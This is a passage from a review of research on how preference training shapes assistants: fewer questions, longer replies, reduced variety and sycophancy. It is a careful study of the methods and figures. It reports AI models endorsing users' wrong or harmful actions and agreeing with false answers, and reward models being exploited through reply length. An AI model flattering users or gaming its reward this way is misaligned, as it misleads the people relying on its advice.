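Follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of support turns, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but κ fell slightly below zero, so they coincided with human clarifications slightly less often than chance would predict. Acknowledgements rose from 1.1% to 2.5%, but κ was still only 5.

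Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the prompt improved agreement only minimally. That is fair for clarifications and acknowledgements but too harsh for follow-ups, where κ rose from 12 to 26, compared with 36 between the two counsellors. The base rates and κ together imply that the prompted model asked a follow-up at about 64% of the points where the human supporter did, up from 18% and compared with about 56% between the counsellors. The model also asked too often at other points, with a follow-up at about 34% of those where the supporter did not ask one, up from 8% and compared with about 21% between the counsellors.

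### Endorsing what users have done

Agreement needs a different comparison, because people who ask for advice about their lives often make no factual claim that a reply could get wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A reply can be sycophantic in this sense even when it contradicts the user, since someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that they did not.

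Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 deployed models explicitly endorsed a user's action. They report that, overall, the models did so 50% more often than humans, but this figure combines quite different comparisons.

The first used 3,027 general requests for advice, with human replies taken from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit answers. People endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was "on average 47% higher". This could mean that the models endorsed about 57% of actions (47% more in relative terms) or about 86% (47 percentage points more). The chart labels, which give differences from the 39% baseline, suggest percentage points. Both rates exclude replies that take no clear side, which left only 885 replies for a typical model, less than a third of the total.

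The second comparison used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose authors had lost the vote, and the models sided with the author in 51% of them. The human rate is 0% only because the posts were selected this way, and individual readers may well have sided with the author and been outvoted. Because every post had the same verdict, the result also cannot show whether the models were lenient or just judged poorly, since a model that chose at random would side with the author about 50% of the time. Testing the models on posts whose authors had won the vote would help to distinguish the two. Even so, an assistant that takes the user's side in half of such disputes is a poor source of a second opinion.

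The third test has no human comparison. Given 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, irresponsibility and self-harm, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a side.

Columnists and Reddit users are also unusual advisers. They write for an audience, and editors or voters decide which replies stand out, usually with little say from the person with the problem. A friend who gives advice in private has more reason to be supportive, and might endorse more than 39% of the same actions. Cheng and colleagues note that their human replies probably reflect American norms, and say they did not intend these replies as a standard for how a model should behave. The comparison is good evidence that assistants are more affirming than public advice-givers, but it is still unclear whether they are more affirming than the friends or relatives users might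 otherwise consult.

### Assistants in 2026

Recent work covers longer exchanges and newer models, but most of it compares the models with some standard other than a human baseline. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models advise simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. GPT-4.1 played seven help-seekers with specified personalities and coping styles, and each spoke to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, making 28 conversations. GPT-5.4, a newer model, judged the advisers' conduct.

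All four advisers wrote more than the help-seekers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 1.8 words for each word it received, in turns averaging about 280 words, and Mistral Medium wrote 3.3, in turns averaging about 590. Every model sometimes offered solutions before exploring the situation. Mistral Medium did so about four times per conversation and the others once or less. The auditor found no case of an adviser rushing past an emotional disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked many questions, nearly four for every statement that reflected back what the help-seeker had said.

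This study has no human baseline. Fonseca and colleagues argue from clinical principles that people in acute stress can absorb little at once, so an adviser should listen before trying to solve the problem. That is a good reason to worry about 590-word replies, but a talk-to-listen ratio of one is not a measured norm for written support. The reported averages also imply that the synthetic help-seekers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per turn, and the same replies would produce a higher ratio with people who wrote less. The framework allows a human to fill any role, so trained counsellors could answer the same seven help-seekers to provide a baseline.

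Two benchmarks of clarification also use no human experts. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on ambiguous questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user has one interpretation in mind and reveals a preference only when the assistant asks about it or gets it wrong. Without any hint that a request was ambiguous, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered immediately. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 incorrect assumptions per conversation, and only 32% of its conversations were free of incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions.

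When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, the results resembled those of the earlier trial with GPT-3.5. Incorrect assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and the measure of irrelevant questions from 0.02 to 0.91. Average conversation length more than doubled, and the share of conversations free of all three faults fell to 25%. For charts, however, that share rose from 20% to 30%.

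Dutta and colleagues got better results with a more careful prompt. They identified recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations and wrote instructions about when to ask and when to assume. The share of faultless conversations rose to 39% for questions, 45% for database queries and 32% for charts. The earlier conversations came from the same three benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Still, the result suggests that prompting can improve the timing of questions as well as their number.

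*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores an assistant on how it handles ambiguous requests. The assistant can ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. It earns one point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Its regret is how far its score falls below that of a reference planner, a program that works with the list of possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. Regret is normalised so that zero means the assistant matches the planner and one means it does no better than the best immediate answer.

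In open-domain question answering, most models asked between one and two questions on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest normalised regret, 0.56, so it gained less than half of what the planner gained by asking. It identified the right meaning 84% of the time. K2-V2 almost never asked and was right 39% of the time. K2-Think V2 asked about four questions and was right 74% of the time, but length and penalties brought its overall score far below zero. In product search, the three models that Ta and colleagues tested had normalised regret between 0.99 and 2.01, so asking questions brought them at best almost no net benefit.

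The two benchmarks differ on how readily current models ask clarifying questions, possibly because Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible in the wording. Both benchmarks consist of ambiguous requests, so neither measures how often an assistant asks for clarification of a clear one. Ta and colleagues' results also depend on the penalty they assign to each word, and a doctor's assistant might reasonably penalise an extra question much less than a shopping assistant would. Ta and colleagues leave validation with human users to future work.

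*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) includes a human baseline. It examines whether speakers adopt each other's language, which people do largely without noticing. Blevins measured this as the share of replies that contain a feature when the preceding message contains it, minus the share of all replies that contain it. If 50% of someone's replies include a negation, but 60% of their replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.10.

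In real English conversations, users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, while ChatGPT adapted to its users two or three times as much. ChatGPT's adaptation score was 0.068 on function words (such as pronouns, articles and negations) and 0.442 on common nouns, compared with 0.035 and 0.141 for its users. People talking to other people scored 0.02 to 0.04 on function words and 0.10 to 0.13 on nouns, based on a collection of everyday dialogues and another of technical support chats. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins studied, but the comparison with human conversation covers only English.

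Some of the difference in nouns probably comes from the tasks. An assistant has to reuse a user's nouns when it summarises or edits their text, tasks that rarely come up in everyday conversation. Mirroring a user's vocabulary also differs from sycophancy, since a reply can use the user's terms to disagree. The study appeared in 2026, but its conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about current assistants.

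### What a human baseline can support

The human rates vary widely. In Shaikh and colleagues' data, follow-up questions made up 8% of persuaders' messages and 28% of supporters', while clarifying questions ranged from 0.3% in persuasion to 3.8% in English lessons. A language teacher may ask a question partly to keep the learner writing, and a persuader may avoid one that invites a refusal. General-purpose assistants move between such roles, so no single human rate is a suitable target for them. Most of the supporters and persuaders were crowdworkers in conversations that researchers arranged, and Shaikh and colleagues say their findings still need checking against natural conversation.

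None of the comparisons of grounding acts measured whether help-seekers felt better understood or received more useful advice when the other party asked more questions. Shaikh and colleagues warn that asking more questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information. The clarification benchmarks come closer to measuring outcomes, because they test whether the assistant identified what the user wanted, but their users are simulated. A study would address both weaknesses if it had human experts and assistants handle the same ambiguous requests from real users, and recorded the outcome as well as the number of questions.

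These comparisons also don't establish what causes the differences. ChatGPT asked far fewer follow-up questions than GPT-3.5-instruct, which suggests that something in its training mattered, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to say what. Blevins does not try to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that differences between their advisers could come from architecture, training data or safety policies. Shaikh and colleagues then trained open models themselves to isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

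## Training experiments on questions, length and variety

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains and give each one the same test to find out which stage changes a habit. This lets them compare the model with the supervised baseline at many points during training.

Preference optimisation combines a set of comparisons, an algorithm and a good deal of extra training, and a before-and-after test measures only their joint effect. Separating their effects takes a further experiment that changes only one of them, for instance by training on the same pairs with the labels shuffled.

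### Questions and acknowledgements

Shaikh and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model with about seven billion parameters, and followed the published recipe for Zephyr, an open assistant. They fine-tuned the model for three passes through UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They then took the checkpoint that agreed best with human supporters on when to use grounding acts and trained it with DPO for three passes through UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons with AI-generated labels, saving ten more checkpoints. All 20 checkpoints wrote the supporter's next message throughout the same 100 emotional support conversations used in the comparison with people.

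Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on κ, the measure of agreement with the human supporters' timing. κ fell as DPO went on. The correlation between the number of training steps and κ was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

A correlation near −1 means that the fall was steady, but it doesn't measure how large the fall was. The significance tests (p < 0.05 for each act) also overstate the evidence, because they treat the ten checkpoints as independent when each one inherits all the training of the one before it. A second DPO run from the same starting point would have been a better check on chance. Some decline was also to be expected because training started from the best-scoring supervised checkpoint, and part of its high score was probably luck.

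Shaikh and colleagues ran the same test on the Archangel models, a suite that other researchers had released for comparing training methods. These are versions of Llama 7B trained on three collections of human feedback, with either DPO or PPO as the last step. The table gives the share of turns that contained each act, with κ × 100 in brackets.

| Model | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
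|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.05% |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (18) | 12.1% (27) | 0.47% (12) |
| Mistral, SFT + DPO | 16.0% (15) | 19.1% (19) | 0.93% (10) |
| Llama, pretrained | 15.6% (18) | 15.3% (23) | 3.01% (14) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (19) | 16.7% (29) | 2.24% (14) |
| Llama, SFT + DPO | 11.2% (12) | 16.1% (18) | 2.11% (5) |
| Llama, SFT + PPO | 12.1% (13) | 14.1% (20) | 2.58% (7) |

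For the Archangel models, Shaikh and colleagues report that base rates fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO and 12.1% after DPO, while κ fell by 39.0% and 42.5% respectively. Their figures for the separate acts suggest that the fall in κ after DPO was closer to 46%. The 7.0% average for PPO combines falls of 20% in follow-up questions and 16% in acknowledgements with a 15% rise in clarifying questions.

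In Shaikh and colleagues' own figures, DPO made grounding acts more common in Mistral, which contradicts their conclusion that these acts became rarer regardless of the base model or the algorithm. Mistral's acknowledgement rate rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human rate, and its rate of clarifying questions doubled. Each message carries only one label, so the rates of the three grounding acts can be added together, and the share of turns with any grounding act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. The model asked about five more clarifying questions in some 1,100 turns, which could easily be chance, but it produced nearly 80 more acknowledgements.

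Most of those extra acknowledgements came at moments when the human supporters did something else. The base rates and κ imply that DPO raised the supervised Mistral's acknowledgement rate from 35% to 39% at points where the supporter acknowledged, and from 9% to 16% at all other points. So DPO made this model acknowledge more often but less selectively.

In all three comparisons (Mistral with DPO, Llama with DPO and Llama with PPO), follow-up questions fell by 20% to 26% and κ fell for every act. Mistral's falls in κ are small relative to the uncertainty, since the 95% interval around each of its values extends nearly eight points or more either way. But κ fell in all nine cases, across two base models, two algorithms and both AI and human feedback, which would be surprising if it were due to chance.

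The supervised baseline also shows that most of the gap between models and people in asking follow-up questions predates preference optimisation. The share of Mistral's turns that contained a follow-up question was 7.8 percentage points below the human supporters' share after supervised fine-tuning and 11.9 points below it after DPO. Llama was 12.7 points below the human share after supervised fine-tuning, and its pretrained version was barely closer. By this measure, preference optimisation accounts for between a fifth and a third of the final gap.

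To look for a cause in the training data, Shaikh and colleagues counted the replies in UltraFeedback that contained a question. Questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of dispreferred ones. With equal numbers of each, a reply containing a question was preferred about 43% of the time. This penalty is mild, but the sample is large enough to rule out chance, and optimisation can turn a mild penalty into a noticeable change in behaviour.

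The count is a crude measure. It includes rhetorical questions and closing offers of further help, and it doesn't compare a question with a direct answer of the same quality. Replies with questions may have lost because they were vague or incomplete. The labels also come from an AI judge, so they cannot show what people would have preferred. The Archangel models partly address this, since they showed a similar fall in follow-up questions after training on human feedback, but Shaikh and colleagues did not count the questions in those datasets.

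They suggest that the problem comes from judging one reply at a time. A rater who sees only the next message can tell whether it is accurate and relevant, but the benefit of a question comes a turn or two later, once the user has answered it. A direct answer therefore has an advantage even when a question would have led to a better conversation. They propose rewarding models over several turns and collecting preferences separately for settings such as tutoring and counselling. If the comparisons favour questions, training should make models ask more of them, and preference optimisation has produced counselling models that ask too many.

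Mistral 7B and the original Llama date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the checkpoint experiment on a larger or newer model. The finding that preference optimisation reduces follow-up questions is therefore well supported for small models from that period but untested for 2026 assistants.

### Length

The evidence on length comes closer to identifying a cause, because one study replaced the learned reward with a simple formula and kept the rest of the training the same. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three comparison datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by human raters. Stack contains answers from technical forums, with upvotes used as a proxy for preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies, one under instructions designed to make it worse.

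Replies became longer in all three settings, and on WebGPT they more than doubled in length. Rewards rose too, so Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise came from length. They grouped replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If PPO had taught the model to write better answers of the same length, rewards should have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from higher rewards within bands, and 98% came from the shift towards longer replies.

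The 2% estimate is shaky because few WebGPT replies after training were as short as those before it, which left few to compare within each length band. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept replies closer to their original length. The share not due to length rose to 15%, which is still small.

They then ran PPO with a reward that ignored everything except length:

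reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest, at 1, when the reply is exactly the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A reply half or one and a half times the target length scores 0.5. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right or even addresses the question.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
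| After PPO with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO with the length reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of learned-reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward models, even though those were trained on between 19,600 and 100,000 comparisons. Each win rate is based on 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

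The judges' preference for long replies may explain part of this result, but not all of it. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which the paper acknowledges may favour length. But when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight replies from the supervised WebGPT model and kept the longest, these replies averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary supervised ones. The model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding and repetition would have moved the policy a long way from the supervised model, so the easiest way to lengthen a reply was to add description. Without the penalty, the length-trained model wrote longer replies (167 tokens) and won less often (53%).

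The experiment shows that a reward with no information about quality can produce the same apparent improvement, as measured by automated judges, as a reward learned from human comparisons. It does not show that PPO improved only length. People might have been able to tell the two kinds of reply apart, but Singhal and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare them.

### How a small preference for length grows

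The comparisons showed a modest preference for longer replies. Always picking the longer reply would identify the preferred one 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models' scores were much more strongly linked to length. Among eight replies to the same prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the variation in scores on WebGPT.

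Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification by tracking how far the reward model scored the preferred reply above the other in each training pair over successive passes. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, which means the model never learned to tell the replies apart. The preferred reply was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong. The reward model seems to have learned length because it was easy to learn, while the raters' other reasons were too varied or subtle for it to pick up.

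A habit that wins 56% of comparisons looks harmless to someone auditing a preference dataset, but it can dominate the reward model's scores if it is easier to detect than accuracy. The same could be true of other surface features, such as a question mark or an opening compliment, though Singhal and colleagues tested only length.

### Length penalties

The obvious remedy is to reward long replies less. Singhal and colleagues added the term (1 − length/N) × σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is the recent standard deviation of rewards. This term adds nothing for a reply of N tokens and half a standard deviation for a reply half that long.

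On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average reply from 94 tokens to 72, compared with 59 before PPO. The penalised model won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model, while the supervised model won 37%, so the penalty preserved part of the improvement. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward at all. Stricter versions of the penalty made such failures more likely, which fits the finding that most of the available reward came from length.

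Indirect methods worked better on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread cut replies from 230 tokens to 128, and the model still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Ignoring overlong replies during training cut the length to 127 tokens, with a 48% win rate. On RLCD, however, rescaling lowered the win rate to 41%, and ignoring overlong replies made training fail on both Stack and RLCD.

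Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the comparisons, by discarding pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often by each margin. The outcome differed completely between datasets:

- On Stack, the correlation between reward and length vanished. PPO then produced replies of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's 203, and these won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.
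- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so once length was gone there was little left for it to use.
- On RLCD, balancing hardly helped, and the correlation stayed at 0.62.

The Stack result shows that preference optimisation need not lengthen replies. With the same base model and algorithm, changing the comparisons was enough to reverse the effect on length. Together, though, the three outcomes show that developers cannot assume a balanced dataset will produce an unbiased reward model, so they have to test the reward model itself.

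### Length in a 2026 recipe

By 2026, developers manage length at several points in training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full open recipe from Amazon, applied to a pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The recipe has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. RLHF comes last because its learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a short final stage gives the policy less time to do so.

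Chang and colleagues observe that the model's final answers, excluding its reasoning, had grown longer during supervised fine-tuning and the rounds of reinforcement learning that reward correct outcomes, without becoming correspondingly more useful. A round of training on following instructions had shortened them only temporarily. The researchers therefore used RLHF partly to make answers more concise. In 2023, by contrast, RLHF was the stage that made answers longer. A developer whose current assistant is long-winded can no longer assume that preference optimisation is the cause.

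The raw material still favours length. Chang and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected replies in three public datasets:

| Dataset | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |

A longer reply may be better, particularly on the difficult requests people bring to public comparison sites, so these differences are not pure bias. They do show how much the incentive for length can vary between datasets. Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts from HH-RLHF, the dataset with the smallest difference. They chose it after trials with the alternatives led to problems such as worse scientific reasoning. They didn't use its preference labels. Instead, an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the policy's replies, so any preference for length would have come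 from that model's training.

They subtracted a penalty that grew linearly with excess length, but only from replies whose raw reward was positive. That condition is odd because reward scores have no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every score would expose more replies to the penalty. The penalty also does not encourage shorter replies on prompts where the policy scores badly.

After this stage, the model's win rate rose from 83% to 89% on a benchmark of hard open-ended requests and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, as judged by another language model. Other abilities that the developers monitored hardly changed. The developers describe no matching run without the length penalty, so the results are evidence that such a penalty can be part of successful training at this scale, but they don't show how much it shortened responses or what drawbacks it had.

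### Variety within and across prompts

Loss of variety has two forms. An assistant may give nearly the same reply each time someone repeats a request, or it may answer unrelated requests with the same opening, structure and tone. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. For variety within a prompt, they scored how much the 16 replies differed from each other and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they took one reply to each prompt and scored how much those replies differed.

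Three scores measured variety, since replies can differ in wording and still make the same point. The first counts distinct sequences of up to five words, adjusted for length. The second is the average distance between vectors that represent the meaning of each reply. The third uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from different replies contradict or imply each other, and treats more contradiction as more variety.

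Kirk and colleagues applied these measures to versions of LLaMA 7B before and after PPO, on summarising Reddit posts and on following general instructions. PPO substantially reduced variety within prompts. It reduced variety across prompts less, and only on some of the measures. PPO started from the supervised model in each case, so the comparison isolates the preference step. However, the supervised model for general instructions had learned from replies written by an OpenAI model, and may already have picked up some of that model's uniformity.

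The same training improved the replies. Kirk and colleagues found that the PPO models did better than the supervised ones, as judged by GPT-4, and that their advantage tended to hold or grow on prompts unlike those in training. Someone who needs one good summary of a document would accept less variety in return for better replies, but someone asking for ten ideas would not.

Whether variety appears to fall also depends on what researchers measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 controlled study, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete replies, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model could be nearly certain of most words and still produce different replies if its few uncertain choices come early and lead to different continuations.

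### Which stage removes the variety

Results from 2026 suggest that the preference step is less dominant than Kirk and colleagues' comparison might imply. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a version after each stage of training. They tested the 7B versions on 15 tasks, again with 16 replies to each prompt.

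Olmo 3 has two main lines of models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and learned to do so from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models. Instruct models answer directly and learned from a broader mixture of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and a round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The table shows the average variety in meaning that remained after each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

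| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

DPO removed 23 percentage points of variety in the Instruct line, more than a third of what remained after supervised fine-tuning, but only four in the Think line. Both lines ended up with about the same variety, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for the largest loss in both. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, found the same pattern in the 70B version of Tülu 3.

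Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO did little to the Think models because their replies had little variety left to lose. If a model already gives nearly the same reply every time, the chosen and rejected replies are both close to what it would have written, and training on the difference changes little. The reweighting formula implies much the same, since a trait that nearly all replies share can hardly become more common.

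This explanation is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than their starting point. The Instruct line's DPO data had about 260,000 pairs, compared with the Think line's 200,000, and also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The Instruct line's supervised training also began from the finished supervised Think model, so its 62% is a partial recovery from 38%. Training the supervised Think model on the Instruct line's DPO data would show whether the starting model or the data made the difference, but Karouzos and colleagues did not do this.

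A model that had lost most of its variety regained about 40% of what it had lost when it was trained on examples from more sources. Developers who want varied replies could therefore gain more from broader supervised data than from changing the preference step. But the Instruct models lost this advantage during DPO and reinforcement learning, so broader examples alone may not be enough.

On average, DPO reduced variety in both the Think and Instruct models, but not on every task. It slightly increased variety for the Think models on three mathematics and coding tasks, and for the Instruct models on a set of school mathematics problems.

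### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the variety in a model's answers consists of mistakes. If a pretrained model gives 16 answers to a sum and half are wrong, training it to be right will make its answers more alike, and that loss of variety is welcome. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing remained among correct replies alone. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety had been errors. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints.

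Open-ended writing has no correct answers to filter by. On story prompts, the fully trained models kept little more than a third of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, while a language model judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Their wording became more varied over the same period, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. A reader who asks for several stories may therefore take a while to notice that they are similar, because the phrasing differs each time.

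Loss of variety is most worrying on questions about contested values. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes such topics, the Think models' replies lost 78% of their variety in meaning. They still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or inconsistency. The Instruct models' replies mostly stopped contradicting each other. These figures cover all stages of training together, so they are weak evidence about preference optimisation in particular.

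Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, as showing that aligned models give highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes. Surveys of finished assistants like this one establish how widespread the problem is among models people use, but they also can't identify which training stage causes it.

Of these side effects, the effect on variety thus has the best recent evidence from training experiments, including one on a model with 70 billion parameters. Comparable evidence on questions would take little work to get, because Olmo 3's published versions include the model before and after DPO. Anyone could give both versions the support conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used and count the follow-up questions, without training anything.

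## Training experiments on agreement, confidence and misleading answers

Researchers disagree about how preference optimisation affects sycophancy. It might create sycophancy in a model that had little, amplify what the supervised model already had, or fail to remove it. Testing the same model before and after preference training can distinguish these possibilities. Sycophancy would rise from almost nothing in the first case, rise from a substantial rate in the second, and change little in the third.

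Some of the disagreement about sycophancy comes from how researchers use the word. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers have used it for agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about sycophancy and both be right, because they measure different behaviours.

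### Agreement before preference training

The main evidence that RLHF merely fails to remove sycophancy comes from Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave models a short biography of a user, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or AI research on which the user would probably have a view. They counted how often the model chose the answer the user would favour, and repeated the test on models with different amounts of RLHF, including none. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and AI research questions, and the rate was similar with no reinforcement learning.

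A flat line at that height is weak evidence that the reward was neutral. If 90% of replies already agree and agreement earns one extra unit of reward, the reweighting formula at β = 1 predicts a rise only to 96%. The zero-step model was also a pretrained model, which may have agreed for a different reason. People who talk to each other online often share opinions, so a model trained to predict web text may continue a conversation with a view like the user's. Most of the questions were matters of opinion, so the test provides little evidence about agreement with factual errors.

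The result did not carry over to OpenAI's pretrained models. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) reports that, on the same kind of test, these models showed little or no tendency to agree with the user, while two further-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, but text-davinci-002 only with supervised fine-tuning, partly on model-written replies that labellers had given the top rating. Imitating top-rated replies resembles best-of-N, so preferences had probably influenced text-davinci-002 too.

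Supervised training without ratings can also produce sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared Google's pretrained PaLM models with versions fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, followed the user's view 26% more often after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples did not teach the model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

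Warmth seems to have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models on warmer, more empathetic replies. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, according to El Dia's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario*, which reports the result published in *Nature* in 2026. The study used supervised examples, so it did not measure the effect of preference optimisation. It does suggest that preference optimisation could do harm indirectly, since a reward for warmth might increase agreement with mistakes even if raters never favoured agreement itself.

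### Following agreement through selection and reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test, measuring three kinds of sycophancy as they optimised more strongly for scores from the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Feedback sycophancy means assessing a text more favourably because the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means moving towards an answer the user has suggested. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.

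The first experiment used best-of-N sampling, with the Claude 2 reward model choosing among up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as N grew. Sharma and colleagues also gave the reward model a modified conversation in which the user had asked for truthful replies. With this request added, it consistently chose less sycophantic replies. The ordinary reward model had therefore passed over some replies that were more truthful, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

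The second experiment tested Claude 2 at intervals during its reinforcement learning. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not. All were present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

This comparison uses the right baseline, but it covers one training run of one company's model, and Claude 2 was trained for several aims at once. The mixed result is what the theory of amplification would predict if the reward gap favours agreement on some kinds of prompt and correction on others. Sharma and colleagues also analysed the preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the traits that made a reply more likely to be preferred.

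Preference optimisation raised some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2 above the level set by earlier training, while best-of-N sampling with its reward model reduced other kinds. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that preference optimisation creates sycophancy, but it does show that preference optimisation can increase sycophancy rather than merely fail to remove it.

### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

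One experiment appears to suggest the opposite. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself across repeated samples or differently worded prompts. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human labels. The researchers wanted to know what happens if the model already has a bad habit.

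They first trained models to have that habit. For sycophancy, they fine-tuned each model on conversations in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong, and a model counted as sycophantic if it confirmed the answer anyway. This is another case in which supervised examples alone can teach agreement. They then applied consistency training and measured the change.

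| Further training | Average change in sycophancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating its own single reply to each prompt | −0.7 |
| Imitating the most probable of three replies | +4.2 |
| Imitating its own reply with a self-assigned score | +6.0 |
| Imitating its own revised reply | +7.8 |
| Giving the same reply with or without a misleading cue | +10.0 |
| Keeping the same internal activations with or without the cue | +18.8 |

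Across the consistency methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of 174 runs. For Llama 3.1, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base (pretrained) models and fell by 0.2 points in the Instruct versions. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF is "strongly protective against sycophancy".

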